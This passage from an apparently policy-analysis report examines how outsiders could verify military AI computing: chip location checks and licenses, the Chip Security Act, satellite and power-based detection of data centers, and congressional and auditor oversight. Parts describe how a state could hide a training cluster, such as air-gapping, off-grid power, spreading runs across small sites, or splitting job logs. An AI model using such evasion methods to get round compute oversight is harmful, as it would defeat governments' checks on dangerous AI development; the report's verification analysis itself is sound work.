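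Ordinary network delays make the result less precise. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles using a dozen or more landmarks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a figure of 20 miles at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Covering the whole world would take fewer than 500 landmarks, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

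That is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a military base from the town next to it. France's classified supercomputer, Asgard, is in a fortress just outside Paris, and a timing check could not distinguish it from a commercial data center in the city. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore, whose user might be an American company or a middleman with ties to China.

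In practice Asgard is air-gapped, so it would not respond at all. An air gap would also cut off Nvidia's own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which sends data about each chip to a cloud service, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. An inspector could instead install a sealed landmark server inside the building, but the army would have to let the inspector in, and counting the chips might then be simpler.

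If thousands of chips sold to a civilian company stopped responding at once, a regulator would have good reason to ask where they were. An exemption for armed forces would make this signal less useful, because "the army has them" would become an acceptable answer that nobody could check.

### Licenses that expire

A chip could also be designed to stop or slow down unless an issuer keeps renewing its license to run. The issuer would sign a small digital file that names the chip and the period or number of operations allowed. The chip would check the signature against a key stored in its hardware, then count down the time or operations remaining. With 30-day licenses, an operator would have to renew three times during a 100-day training run, and the issuer could ask for an account of the work each time.

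Licensing can work without a live connection, because staff can carry the license files into an air-gapped building on a disk, as they do with software updates. It does need a clock or counter that the owner can't reset. An owner who refuses to cooperate loses the use of the chips, so the license issuer has some power over a site it can't enter.

That power depends on how well the protection holds. A state with its own chip laboratories could study the hardware for years and may well find a way around the protection. An army with enough bargaining power could also insist on licenses that last for the chip's whole working life, which would leave the issuer with no influence after delivery.

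No law appears to require such licenses yet. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes an earlier plan by Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, to stop chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls. He now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a license to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

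| Method | What it needs from the site | Effect of an air gap | What an uncooperative owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | A physical count after delivery | None | Refuse the count or report working chips as broken |
| Location check | A network connection | Stops the check | Disconnect the chips |
| Built-in license | Regular renewal, by network or disk | Makes renewal slower | Try to break the protection |

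### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some tracking of exported chips. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the House defense bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether chips have been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the department names.

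The department can choose among several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another body the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks that use a landmark server
- other methods that the department finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips

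It can also set different requirements for different regions and buyers, and may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The bill doesn't direct it to require kill switches, hardware changes or any tracking of chips inside the United States. The bill's text only prevents anyone from reading it as an instruction to require kill switches. It doesn't forbid them, although CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims it does.

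Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and it applies especially to armed forces, which have trucks, guards and closed roads. Rehman also notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms was 180 days in the 2025 version. Other provisions also became weaker. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required companies to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under the June text, the department "may" require such reports.

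The Chip Security Act was not law as of December 4, 2026. The House had passed its defense bill 216 to 212 in July, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. By August the Senate's version included the act and two other chip bills, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. House and Senate leaders then agreed to put all three into the final defense bill. On December 3 they got the last approval they needed, from Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The leaders had not yet released the final text, which may differ from Huizenga's.

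### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet them, and that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account, Newsroom America reports.

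Foster cosponsored the bill, so he is not a neutral witness, but Nvidia's actions support him. On November 30 it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, though it has not said when the requirement will start. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Voltgrid News reports that the signed statements the tool relies on work only on the two newest generations of Nvidia chips, although Transformer reports that a similar check was successfully demonstrated on the older H100.

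The association's doubts about scale are more reasonable. A system that works for 100,000 chips with willing owners might not work for millions of chips if some owners want to cheat. This dispute matters less for military sites, because both sides are mainly discussing chips with a network connection.

### Chips that never leave the country

The bill's largest gap is domestic military purchases. The AI Arsenal program would put most of its chips in the United States, where the bill would not apply. The chips in intelligence agencies and classified clouds are also mostly in the country. The Commerce Department would learn nothing new about any of these chips if the bill passed.

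American forces overseas are a less obvious case. The Pentagon wants some regional computing centers outside the United States, and export law generally defines an export as a shipment out of the country. The June text has no exception for the armed forces, so its literal wording would cover chips that the Pentagon sends to a base in Germany. The Commerce Department could probably meet the requirement with a short statement from the Pentagon that the chips are accounted for. The department also decides how to treat each type of buyer, and is unlikely to send auditors to an American base.

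Allied armies that import American chips would come under the act more clearly. The British defense ministry's Google cloud has no internet connection, which rules out location checks and leaves audits or written statements. Under the act, an American company can provide a written statement only if it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, which might be hard where a foreign army runs the machines. The Commerce Department could let the ally do the audit itself, as it did with some exported computers in the 1990s. But the check would only establish whether the chips had gone to a country such as China, so a British base would pass it whatever the machines were computing.

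Other countries could pass laws to close the gap at home. A legislature could, for example, require every chip supplier to give an office with security clearance a record of its sales to the armed forces. The supplier already has the figures, so this would need no new technology and no access to the base.

### Military objections to chip-level control

A license that a chip maker had to renew would conflict with NSPM-11, the White House memorandum against letting companies disable the military's AI. Foster's planned bill would therefore need either an exception for the armed forces or a rule letting the Pentagon issue its own licenses. Either would remove the conflict but leave no outside control over military chips.

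Location checks don't have to disable anything, so they fit the memorandum better. The objection, raised in both the United States and China, is that an enemy might exploit the same channel. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold there, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

The danger depends on what the chip transmits. A location accurate to 20 miles adds little to what an enemy knows about a large, fixed data center, since satellites can photograph the building. But even a rough location for the shipping-container computers that the Pentagon wants in the field could help an enemy search for a headquarters. Converge Digest reports that Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how much power each chip draws and how busy it is. A rival that intercepted this data from a military site might be able to tell when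 a training run began or when the army was preparing for an operation. Nvidia has published the data-collection program's code, so owners can check what it sends.

Supporters of the bill have a good answer for isolated sites. The options include on-site audits, which CAIS Action Fund presents as a way to protect air-gapped data centers. An audit adds no transmitter or remote connection to the chip. The remaining risk is that someone could steal the list of results, which would reveal how many chips an army had and roughly where they were. A stolen copy of the army's own inventory, which it has to keep anyway, would reveal the same information.

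The safety argument is therefore a strong objection to remote shutdown and continuous monitoring but a weak one to serial numbers and occasional counts. An armed force that also opposes counting probably wants to keep its total capacity secret, which may be legitimate but has little to do with the safety of the chips.

### China's army: imports, smuggling and Huawei

Public records of Chinese military purchases show a preference for American chips, but the quantities are very small. In a 2022 study, CSET identified 97 AI chips in army purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies. The tenders that Reuters reviewed in 2024 included six Nvidia A100s for the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with military ties, and four Nvidia chips requested by an army unit in Wuxi. Purchases this small do not show that the army has a large cluster.

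Smuggling prosecutions involve larger numbers of chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China, alleging that they used dummy servers to deceive auditors. If so, inspectors at a military site would need to test machines as well as count them. No army unit appears to have been publicly named as the final user in either case.

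Most smuggling probably never reaches a court. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but said the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. He had earlier said there was "no evidence" of diversion, according to CAIS Action Fund.

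The Chip Security Act could make smuggling harder, and location checks could expose chips connected to the internet in the wrong country. Those checks would not detect chips on a military buyer's air-gapped network, though the chips' disappearance from their approved site might still expose the smuggler. Huizenga's text would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress every year on how China's missile force uses AI, including American chips. Part of the report could be classified.

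American tracking cannot cover chips that China designs and makes itself. Huawei sells directly to Chinese customers, and the only people who could audit those sales work for the company or the Chinese government. Estimates of its output differ. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, which implies roughly 300,000 in 2025.

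Part of the difference may come from what each source counts, since one 910C contains two processors. If the gap really is 100,000 chips, it equals about 80,000 H100s, because a 910C is roughly four-fifths as fast as an H100. That would be enough to carry out almost three runs of 10^26 operations at the same time, each lasting 100 days.

### How a 1% error hides a large cluster

A regulator or foreign government could try to find hidden military chips by subtraction:

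Missing chips = chips made − chips with known owners − chips scrapped

This works well only if all the figures on the right are very accurate. The table applies different errors to Epoch AI's figure for the world's stock, which is roughly 15 million H100 equivalents. The last column assumes 100-day runs at 40% utilization, as before.

| Error in the world total | H100 equivalents | Runs of 10^26 operations at once |
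|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 30,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 150,000 | 5 |
| 5% | 750,000 | about 26 |
| 10% | 1.5 million | about 52 |

The 1% row represents slightly more computing power than one of five equal AI Arsenal sites, whose roughly 34,000 Rubin chips would match about 136,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Applying the mistake about working processors described above to the whole stock would produce an error of about 6%. An estimate built from public sources therefore can neither confirm nor rule out a hidden cluster. The world's stock also keeps growing, so the same percentage amounts to more hidden chips every year.

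Full access to manufacturers' records would remove much of the error, because manufacturers know exactly how many chips they shipped. The number of chips scrapped would still be uncertain. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, it reported about 150 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days, a rate of about 6% of its chips a year, though some of those chips may have been repairable. Suppose that owners around the world wrote off 3% of their chips each year and that a third of these still worked. Working chips equivalent to about 150,000 H100s would disappear from the records each year. A regulator could ask owners to hand in their dead chips, but armed forces often prefer to destroy equipment from secret networks themselves.

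The method is much more useful on a smaller scale. If a legislature's auditors could see all of the Pentagon's purchases for the AI Arsenal, a 1% error in about 170,000 Rubins would be 1,700 chips. A 100-day run at California's threshold needs 7,200 chips with 16-bit numbers, more than four times as many, although 1,700 would be barely enough with 8-bit numbers. A foreign government estimating the same program from world totals could miss all of it with an error of less than 5%.

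## Can outsiders detect and measure a self-powered computing site?

Satellite images are usually enough to recognize a large AI data center and estimate its power capacity, often to within a factor of two. A site that generates its own electricity is not much harder to recognize, because its power plant is also easy to see in the images. But recognition becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, and at any size the images don't show what the chips are computing.

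### From chips to megawatts

A 100-day run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, needs about 29,000 H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw about 38 megawatts. This is the servers' rated power, without cooling. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that busy servers use about 80% of their rated power and that cooling adds another 60%, which brings the total to 47 megawatts.

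The table applies Parshall's assumptions to servers with Nvidia's B200, which is one generation after the H100. For the Rubin, it uses the earlier assumption of 250 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips, including cooling.

| Hardware | 10^26 operations in 100 days | A cluster ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, servers only | 38 megawatts | 380 megawatts |
| H100, 16-bit, with cooling | 47 megawatts | 470 megawatts |
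| B200, 16-bit, with cooling | about 30 megawatts | about 300 megawatts |
| Rubin, 16-bit, with cooling | 25 megawatts | 250 megawatts |
| Rubin, 8-bit, with cooling | about 6 megawatts | about 57 megawatts |

Part of the drop in the last row comes from the number format. An H100 can use 8-bit numbers too, which would halve its figures.

Most military bases use less electricity than a large cluster would. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, estimated in 2018 that 40 megawatts of generating capacity would cover the average demand of about nine in ten American bases. A 25-megawatt cluster would be a major new load at most of them, and a 250-megawatt cluster would use several times as much electricity as the rest of the base.

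Each of the small reactors that the Pentagon is planning would also produce too little power for either cluster. Project Pele, a transportable reactor, should produce between 1 and 5 megawatts, so the 25-megawatt cluster would need at least five. The Army's Janus program wants microreactors of up to about 20 megawatts on its bases. Two 20-megawatt reactors could run the same cluster, but the larger cluster would need 13.

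Naval reactors are closer to the right size. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 of them, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and think a state could probably set up that much power secretly. But most of these reactors are on submarines and aircraft carriers, where much of their energy turns the propellers. They are therefore stronger evidence that a navy can build such a plant than that it has spare power on land.

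A given training run also needs less power each year, which makes it harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a run that needs 38 megawatts today would need about 9 in three years. If better algorithms also cut the required operations by two-thirds each year, training an equally capable model would take 8 megawatts after one year.

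A military that wants to keep up with the best private laboratories, by contrast, would need larger and larger sites, because the laboratories' own sites are growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Remote sensing is therefore likely to remain good at finding the largest programs even as it loses the ability to enforce a fixed compute threshold.

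### What a large cluster gives away

| Signal | Who can observe it, and how | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Anyone, with free or commercial satellite images | Existence and rough size |
| Cooling equipment | Companies and governments, with sharp satellite images | Size |
| Waste heat | Governments and a few companies, with thermal satellites | Whether the site is running |
| Power lines and substations | Anyone, with satellite images; the utility, with its meters | Existence and size |
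| Generators and turbines | Companies and governments, with satellites or aircraft | Existence and maximum power |
| Fuel deliveries | Fuel suppliers, from their records; satellite owners, with frequent images | Whether the generators are running, and roughly how much |
| Staff | Satellite owners, from parked cars; intelligence agencies, from human sources | Activity, and sometimes use |

Construction is the easiest stage to watch. The EU's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels 10 meters wide, enough to show cleared land and large roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used these images and sharper ones to follow a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from April 3, 2025 shows unfinished foundations, but on April 21 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete.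 Images taken before a building has a roof may even show how many rows of racks it will hold.

Once the roof is on, cooling equipment is the best guide to a data center's size. A warehouse may be just as big, but it doesn't need rows of large fans. To count the fans, analysts need satellite images with pixels about 30 centimeters wide. Companies such as Airbus, Planet and Vantor sell satellite images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on sharpness and the area.

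Governments have better imaging satellites than companies do. Arms control treaties call these satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means". In 2019 President Trump posted a satellite photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts estimated that each pixel covered a patch of ground about 10 centimeters wide or smaller. Governments can also influence what the public sees. American satellite companies need a federal license, and in 2001 the US government bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan.

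Thermal images can show whether a finished building is in use. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. That should be sharp enough to distinguish individual buildings, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research.

Parked cars are weak evidence, because a base may have thousands of workers who have nothing to do with the data center.

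### Measuring Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for estimating how many chips a building holds. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, an analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

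IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the servers and network.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. A cooling unit's true capacity could in theory be twice or half the model's estimate, but Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

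An analyst who misidentifies the equipment can make a much larger mistake. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, is probably the best public test of the method in a country that publishes little about its AI hardware. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded one zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than an AI data center would need. They estimated 286 megawatts of IT power for the four finished buildings in the other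 two zones.

The images also show signs that three of the buildings are running. Some fans have colored "ghosts" because a satellite may record each color at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts only 170 megawatts as operating and projects 216 when the fourth building opens, which it estimates will be in late December. The 216 megawatts are about 76% of 286 megawatts, which matches the reported share of racks in use in the area. Cottier and Bye estimate that the three open buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The low figure would be enough for one 100-day run at California's threshold, and the high figure for almost five.

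Much of this estimate depends on information that satellites can't provide. Huawei makes its own chips, so Cottier and Bye could use its sales to work out which chips it had probably installed. They also had Huawei's documents about its servers and a local government's announcement that the fourth building was complete.

An observer of a secret military site might have to guess the type of chip. If Horinger's 170 megawatts powered Nvidia's GB200 servers instead, the site would have the computing power of about 225,000 H100s, based on Parshall's figures for those servers. That is nearly three times the actual estimate, so a wrong guess about the chips could distort the estimate more than a typical error in the cooling model.

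In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit often lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Outsiders can use these permits to check their estimates of a site's power capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. American military bases generally need air permits too, so a computing site on one may leave the same kind of record. Observers probably can't count on finding such a record for a Chinese or Russian base.

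### When a site generates its own power

Electricity records can reveal much smaller loads than satellites can. Parshall calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households, and that a utility could almost always identify such a cluster if the cluster had its own meter. Training clusters are recognizable because they run around the clock, while most businesses use far less power at night.

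BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, has already done something similar. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from it, at roughly 4,000 sites that used perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A site that never buys power from the grid leaves no such record, and Parshall's study does not cover off-grid power. This mostly hinders regulators in the same country, because a foreign government can't normally read another country's electricity meters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, while a state can use satellites without anyone's permission. A foreign observer therefore gains more evidence from seeing a power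 plant beside the data center than it loses from the missing grid records.

Gas turbines are easy to count from above. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but a photograph from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began to remove the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Such images would show the most power a site can generate, but not how much it uses, because operators install spare turbines. A plane would normally need permission to fly over a military base, so an observer would have to rely on satellites there.

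A self-powered site also gives off nearly three times as much heat as a site that draws the same power from a distant plant. A gas turbine that turns 35% of its fuel into electricity burns about 71 megawatts of gas to generate 25. The turbine releases the other 46 megawatts as heat, and the chips and their cooling turn the 25 megawatts of electricity into heat as well. Small reactors have similar efficiencies, so replacing the turbines with a reactor would not remove this heat signal.

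The fuel deliveries an outsider could see depend on the type of power plant. Diesel generators supplying 25 megawatts would need about 43,000 gallons a day, or four to five road tankers. A satellite that passed once a day would miss most of the tankers, but it could photograph the site's storage tanks. Gas normally arrives by pipeline. Building the pipeline leaves a visible strip of disturbed ground, but there is no delivery traffic afterwards. The gas company would know how much it delivered, so a domestic regulator might learn from its records some of what the electricity meter would have shown. A nuclear reactor can run for years without new fuel.

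A site without a grid connection also doesn't need a large substation, which analysts often use to check their estimates. At Colossus, the Memphis utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from an image that another substation of similar size could supply about the same amount, which matched the utility's announcements. Analysts can do a similar check with turbines if they can identify the model, since manufacturers publish each model's output.

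Many military sites will probably have both a grid connection and their own power plant. The utility's records would then understate a site's total electricity use, but an observer could use the turbines to help estimate the rest.

### Finding a site nobody has announced

Satellites appear to detect data centers reliably above about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base this figure on an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which identified every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s. A 10-megawatt data center fits in a building of some 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers that are unusual on a building so small. A 1-megawatt data center could use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

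The 10-megawatt figure comes from one small study, and recognizing a data center in a photograph is easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are well suited to finding unknown data centers, even large ones, because the buildings can look too ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were trying to hide it, they think observers could not rule out a cluster equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

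Epoch AI's database shows how much a small team can find with public sources. It started in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The sites it misses include many below 100 megawatts. Most of the searches began with a lead, such as a company announcement or a news report. For example, after reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. An armed force may never provide such a lead.

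However, the locations of most large bases are public, so an observer has much less land to search. Fort Bliss covers about 4,500 square kilometers, so commercial images of the whole base at $15 per square kilometer would cost about $68,000. That is a lot for a small research group but very little for a government. An observer could also look for new construction in free images and then buy sharp images of only those places.

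Five equal AI Arsenal sites would each draw nearly 120 megawatts, far above the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Even the 25-megawatt cluster should be visible. But the same run on Rubin chips with 8-bit numbers needs only about 6 megawatts, so a run at California's threshold may already be too small for satellites to find.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for data centers. They note that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts and that a state could spread a large run over many sites of that size. Their advice makes sense for a treaty that gives inspectors access to chip factories. Without such access, observers must rely on public estimates of the world's chips, which are too rough to reveal a hidden cluster.

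Large data centers without AI chips can also be mistaken for AI sites. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can be used to distinguish the two, and armed forces have plenty of ordinary computers for communications and records. Horinger suggests that large sites can often be distinguished, because AI servers need much more cooling for the same floor space. Cottier and Bye say they tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average. Comparing cooling or power with floor space would be less useful for a small AI cluster inside a larger military data center.

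### Learning what a known base is computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates finding hidden data centers from accounting for the use of known ones. It treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, most of which involve the chips or the people who work with them.

Remote images of a known site can set an upper limit on how much computing it could do. A 120-megawatt site could power about 480 racks of Rubin chips, enough for almost five simultaneous 100-day training runs at California's threshold. If the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the number of runs is between three and seven. The site might also be doing no training at all, because the same chips can run finished models for thousands of users.

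The pattern of a site's power use might distinguish training from inference. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Parshall cites research by Kimpson and colleagues that used this pattern, measured at a building's meter, to tell the two apart, and reports that the same is possible farther up the grid. Scher and Thiergart think such methods would probably be difficult to use against a state that wanted to mislead its inspectors.

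A self-powered base has no outside meter to read, and an inspector could install one only with the owner's permission. Satellites are a poor substitute because they take occasional pictures rather than continuous measurements. Epoch AI's history of Horinger, for example, draws on just seven high-resolution images taken over several years. A thermal image could show that a building was hot, and a series of them might show that it stayed hot day and night, but a busy inference service could look the same as a training run.

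Even a perfect power record would not reveal a model's purpose. An army might train one model to translate documents and another to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks, using the same chips for the same number of days. Outsiders already have this problem with El Capitan, even though its speed and power use are public.

Evidence about a site's purpose is more likely to come from people, documents and intercepted communications. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to advanced AI or chip production. Some may leave public traces, such as papers and job histories, but intelligence agencies can learn much more. Baker and colleagues note that states could gather this intelligence without the other side's cooperation, but that outsiders would find the results harder to verify. A government might know that a rival was training a dangerous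 model at a military base and still be unable to convince other countries without exposing its source.

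## What can a country's own legislature and watchdogs see?

Congress can find out more about American military computing than any other outsider, because it controls the money and some of its members and staff are allowed to see classified information. A committee could ask the Pentagon how many chips a site holds and how large its biggest training run was. But no law appears to require the armed forces to report those figures unless asked, and few of the people with access could judge a technical answer. The public depends mostly on land leases, air permits and lawsuits for information, and all of these are subject to national security exceptions.

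| Channel | What it can demand | What stays secret | Ability to judge a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and defense bills | Budget details, reports, testimony | Classified programs, from the public and most members | Weak |
| Cleared committees | Classified budgets and briefings | The most sensitive programs, from all but a few leaders | Weak |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records and interviews | Some intelligence activities | Moderate |
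| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | Subjects the agency's head puts off limits | Moderate |
| Security rules for national security systems | Proof that a system is secure | Nearly everything, from the public | Strong, but inside the Pentagon |

### What Congress can demand

Money for a single military data center can come from several bills. The defense appropriations bill normally pays for equipment such as chips, but the Senate Appropriations Committee notes that other bills cover military construction and nuclear weapons programs. A member of Congress who wanted to know the full cost of a site would have to add up the parts, some of which could be classified.

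The committee also complains that budget details arrive late. In one case the Pentagon did not ask for authority to sign multiyear contracts until it sent a correction, months after the official request. The committee acknowledges a modest improvement this year and has added reporting requirements to get the details sooner.

Congress can enforce such requirements by holding back money. In December 2025 it withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until he handed over unedited video of military strikes on boats. It could similarly withhold money for chips if the Pentagon failed to report on its training runs.

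The Pentagon asked for all of the AI Arsenal money through reconciliation, which makes it harder for Congress to attach conditions to the money. The Senate's Byrd rule lets any senator object to parts of a reconciliation bill that don't affect the budget. A duty to report training runs would probably be open to that objection, and keeping it would then take 60 votes. Congress could put the duty in the annual defense authorization bill instead, but then the money and the condition would be in separate laws.

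### Classified annexes and cleared committees

Congress puts secret spending in classified annexes to its defense and intelligence bills. The public act can refer to the annex and give it the force of law. Any member of Congress can normally ask to read an annex in a secure room, but few do, and they can't discuss it in public. Members don't need a security clearance, but their staff do, so most members have to read it without their usual advisers.

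The public sees only one total for each of the two intelligence budgets, which together came to about $106 billion in fiscal 2024. The spy agencies' secret $9 billion request for chips would be about 8% of that. If Congress approved it all in one year, the totals might rise noticeably, but outsiders could not tell whether the increase had paid for chips or satellites.

US law requires spy agencies to keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. That probably covers a major AI program, though the law has no provision on computing. Separate rules cover the Pentagon's most secret projects, which are called special access programs. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees at least 30 days before starting one and report on these programs every year. The defense secretary can limit the details of a particularly sensitive program to the committees'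 chairs and senior minority members, who would have very little expert help.

Congress could therefore know about a secret AI data center long before any satellite photographed it. Whether the committees learned anything about the models would depend on what they asked.

### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO has a legal right to agency records, and many of its auditors have clearances. It can sue an agency that refuses to hand records over, except when they concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. A lawsuit may also fail. GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for the records of his energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case because GAO's head had no standing to bring it.

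In 2022, GAO reported that a preliminary Pentagon inventory listed 685 AI projects. The inventory excluded classified projects, where an outside check would be most useful.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit, so they have easier access than GAO. The Pentagon's inspector general can see almost everything, but the defense secretary may stop an audit that involves operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters if national security requires it. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, so the committees would know there was something to ask about.

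Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the firings unlawful because Congress hadn't received the required notice, but she did not reinstate anyone.

### Separate rules for national security systems

Most federal computers must meet security standards from a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Different rules cover systems used for intelligence, codebreaking, weapons or military command, and the director of the NSA helps to set and enforce them. The NSA probably has more people who understand large computing clusters than any other body in the table, but it is part of the Pentagon and runs such clusters itself. The rules are also meant to keep intruders out, not to record what the owner trains.

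White House guidance from April 2025 told agencies to list their uses of AI every year, but exempted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 removes the Biden-era safeguards without replacing them. EPIC is a privacy group that wants stricter rules. The governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered could restore some of the safeguards.

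### Checking a run without seeing the model

An auditor can check how much computing went into a model without understanding the model, using the number of chips, the length of the job and the utilization. One of five equal AI Arsenal sites, with about 34,000 Rubin chips, could perform 1.7 × 10^27 operations in a year at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, enough for 17 runs at California's threshold. If the site's logs showed that its largest job had used 2,000 chips for ten days, that job would have performed about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU's threshold.

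This is simple arithmetic, but reading the logs takes some skill. Long training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy of the model, so an accurate log may show one run as dozens of separate jobs. A dishonest operator could also split a run deliberately or give the parts misleading names. The auditor would need someone able to trace these copies from one job to the next.

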